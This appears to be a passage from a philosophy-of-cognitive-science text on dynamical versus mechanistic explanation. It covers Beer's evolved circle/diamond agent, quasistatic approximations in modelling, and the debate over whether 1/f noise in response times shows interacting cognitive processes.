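Zednik's case is stronger for the agent than for the infant model, because Beer cut one of the agent's connections and got the error he predicted. The infant model separates the influence of the lids, the cue and past reaches, and experimenters can change each of these. But it is a sketch of a mechanism, because nobody has identified the neural parts that correspond to its terms, and the modellers adjusted the strengths by hand.

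Beer's agent raises a different difficulty because he invented it. *Minimal model explanations of cognition* (Brancazio and Meyer, 2023) argues that such simple models can be explanatory and can expose mistaken assumptions about which behaviours need internal representations. Beer compared the agent to Galileo's frictionless planes, which clarified a principle of motion without matching any real surface. The agent shows that a system can tell circles from diamonds without a circle detector but, like the robots, it doesn't show that animals do so. Beer had not yet checked whether other agents evolved for the task used the same strategy.

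### What a modeller holds fixed

Van Gelder had said that the governor operates so smoothly that any division of its operation into steps would be arbitrary. The philosophers Naftali Weinberger and Colin Allen reply that smooth equations don't show this, since modellers make divisions when they write and analyse the equations. For example, a modeller can hold engine speed constant in the equation for the governor's arms and work out where the arms would settle. Beer did much the same when he held an object still to draw his map, and so did Beer and Williams when they held the sensory input fixed.

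This method, called a quasistatic approximation, works best when the variable held fixed changes slowly. Suppose a state x moves towards a target at the rate (target − x)/τ, while the target itself moves at a steady speed v. The state eventually trails the target by v × τ. If v is 1, the lag is 0.1 when τ is 0.1, which a modeller might ignore, but 2 when τ is 2. Beer could not ignore the lag because it produces the sweeps, so after drawing the map he had to trace how the moving agent departed from the map.

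A boundary between agent and world may therefore come from the modeller's choice of what to hold fixed. Weinberger and Allen conclude that we can learn little from an equation's form about whether a system has separable parts or computes. Evidence like Beer's, which came from cutting a connection, is more useful because it shows what a part does.

### Noise in response times

Some dynamicists hoped that a statistic could show whether a mind has separable parts. When someone responds to a signal a thousand times, the response times drift up and down in slow and fast waves. If the trials were independent, waves of all frequencies would have equal power. In 1/f noise, a wave's power is inversely proportional to its frequency, so waves ten times as long have ten times the power.

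In 2003 Guy Van Orden, John Holden and Michael Turvey reported roughly this pattern when people responded to a simple signal or read words aloud. They took it as a sign that cognitive processes change one another across the whole system, instead of each adding its own delay. They compared the mind to a sandpile on the verge of an avalanche, where one more grain can move anything from a few grains to a whole slope.

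Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Simon Farrell and Roger Ratcliff objected in 2004 and 2005 that much simpler processes produce the same pattern. A calculation shows how. Suppose three unrelated influences on response time vary equally but fade at different rates, falling to 37 per cent of their strength after 1, 10 and 100 trials. They might be the after-effect of the last response, changes in attention and slow changes in alertness. Their power, in arbitrary units, is:

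| Length of wave | Fades over 1 trial | Fades over 10 trials | Fades over 100 trials | Sum | Exact 1/f noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 trials | 2.2 | 19.7 | 77.5 | 99 | 112 |
| 50 trials | 2.1 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 5 trials | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The sum is close to 1/f noise, even though none of the influences is 1/f noise and none affects the others. The difference would become obvious for waves 5,000 trials long, where the sum is about 220 and exact 1/f noise would be about 1,120. But measuring such waves would take tens of thousands of trials, and adding a fourth influence that faded even more slowly would hide the difference again.

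Van Orden's side could fairly object that nobody had identified these influences independently, and that a theorist who can add as many as needed can fit almost any spectrum. This objection weakens the simpler account as a theory of response times, but it doesn't restore 1/f noise as evidence for interaction across the whole system.

Espen Ihlen and Beatrix Vereijken accepted in 2010 that 1/f noise can't distinguish the two accounts. They looked instead for bursts, in which the size of the fluctuations changes over both short and long periods, and found them in many series of response times. They took the bursts as evidence that slow and fast processes interact. Occasional lapses of attention would also produce bursts, though it is less clear that lapses alone would produce them over such a wide range of time scales.
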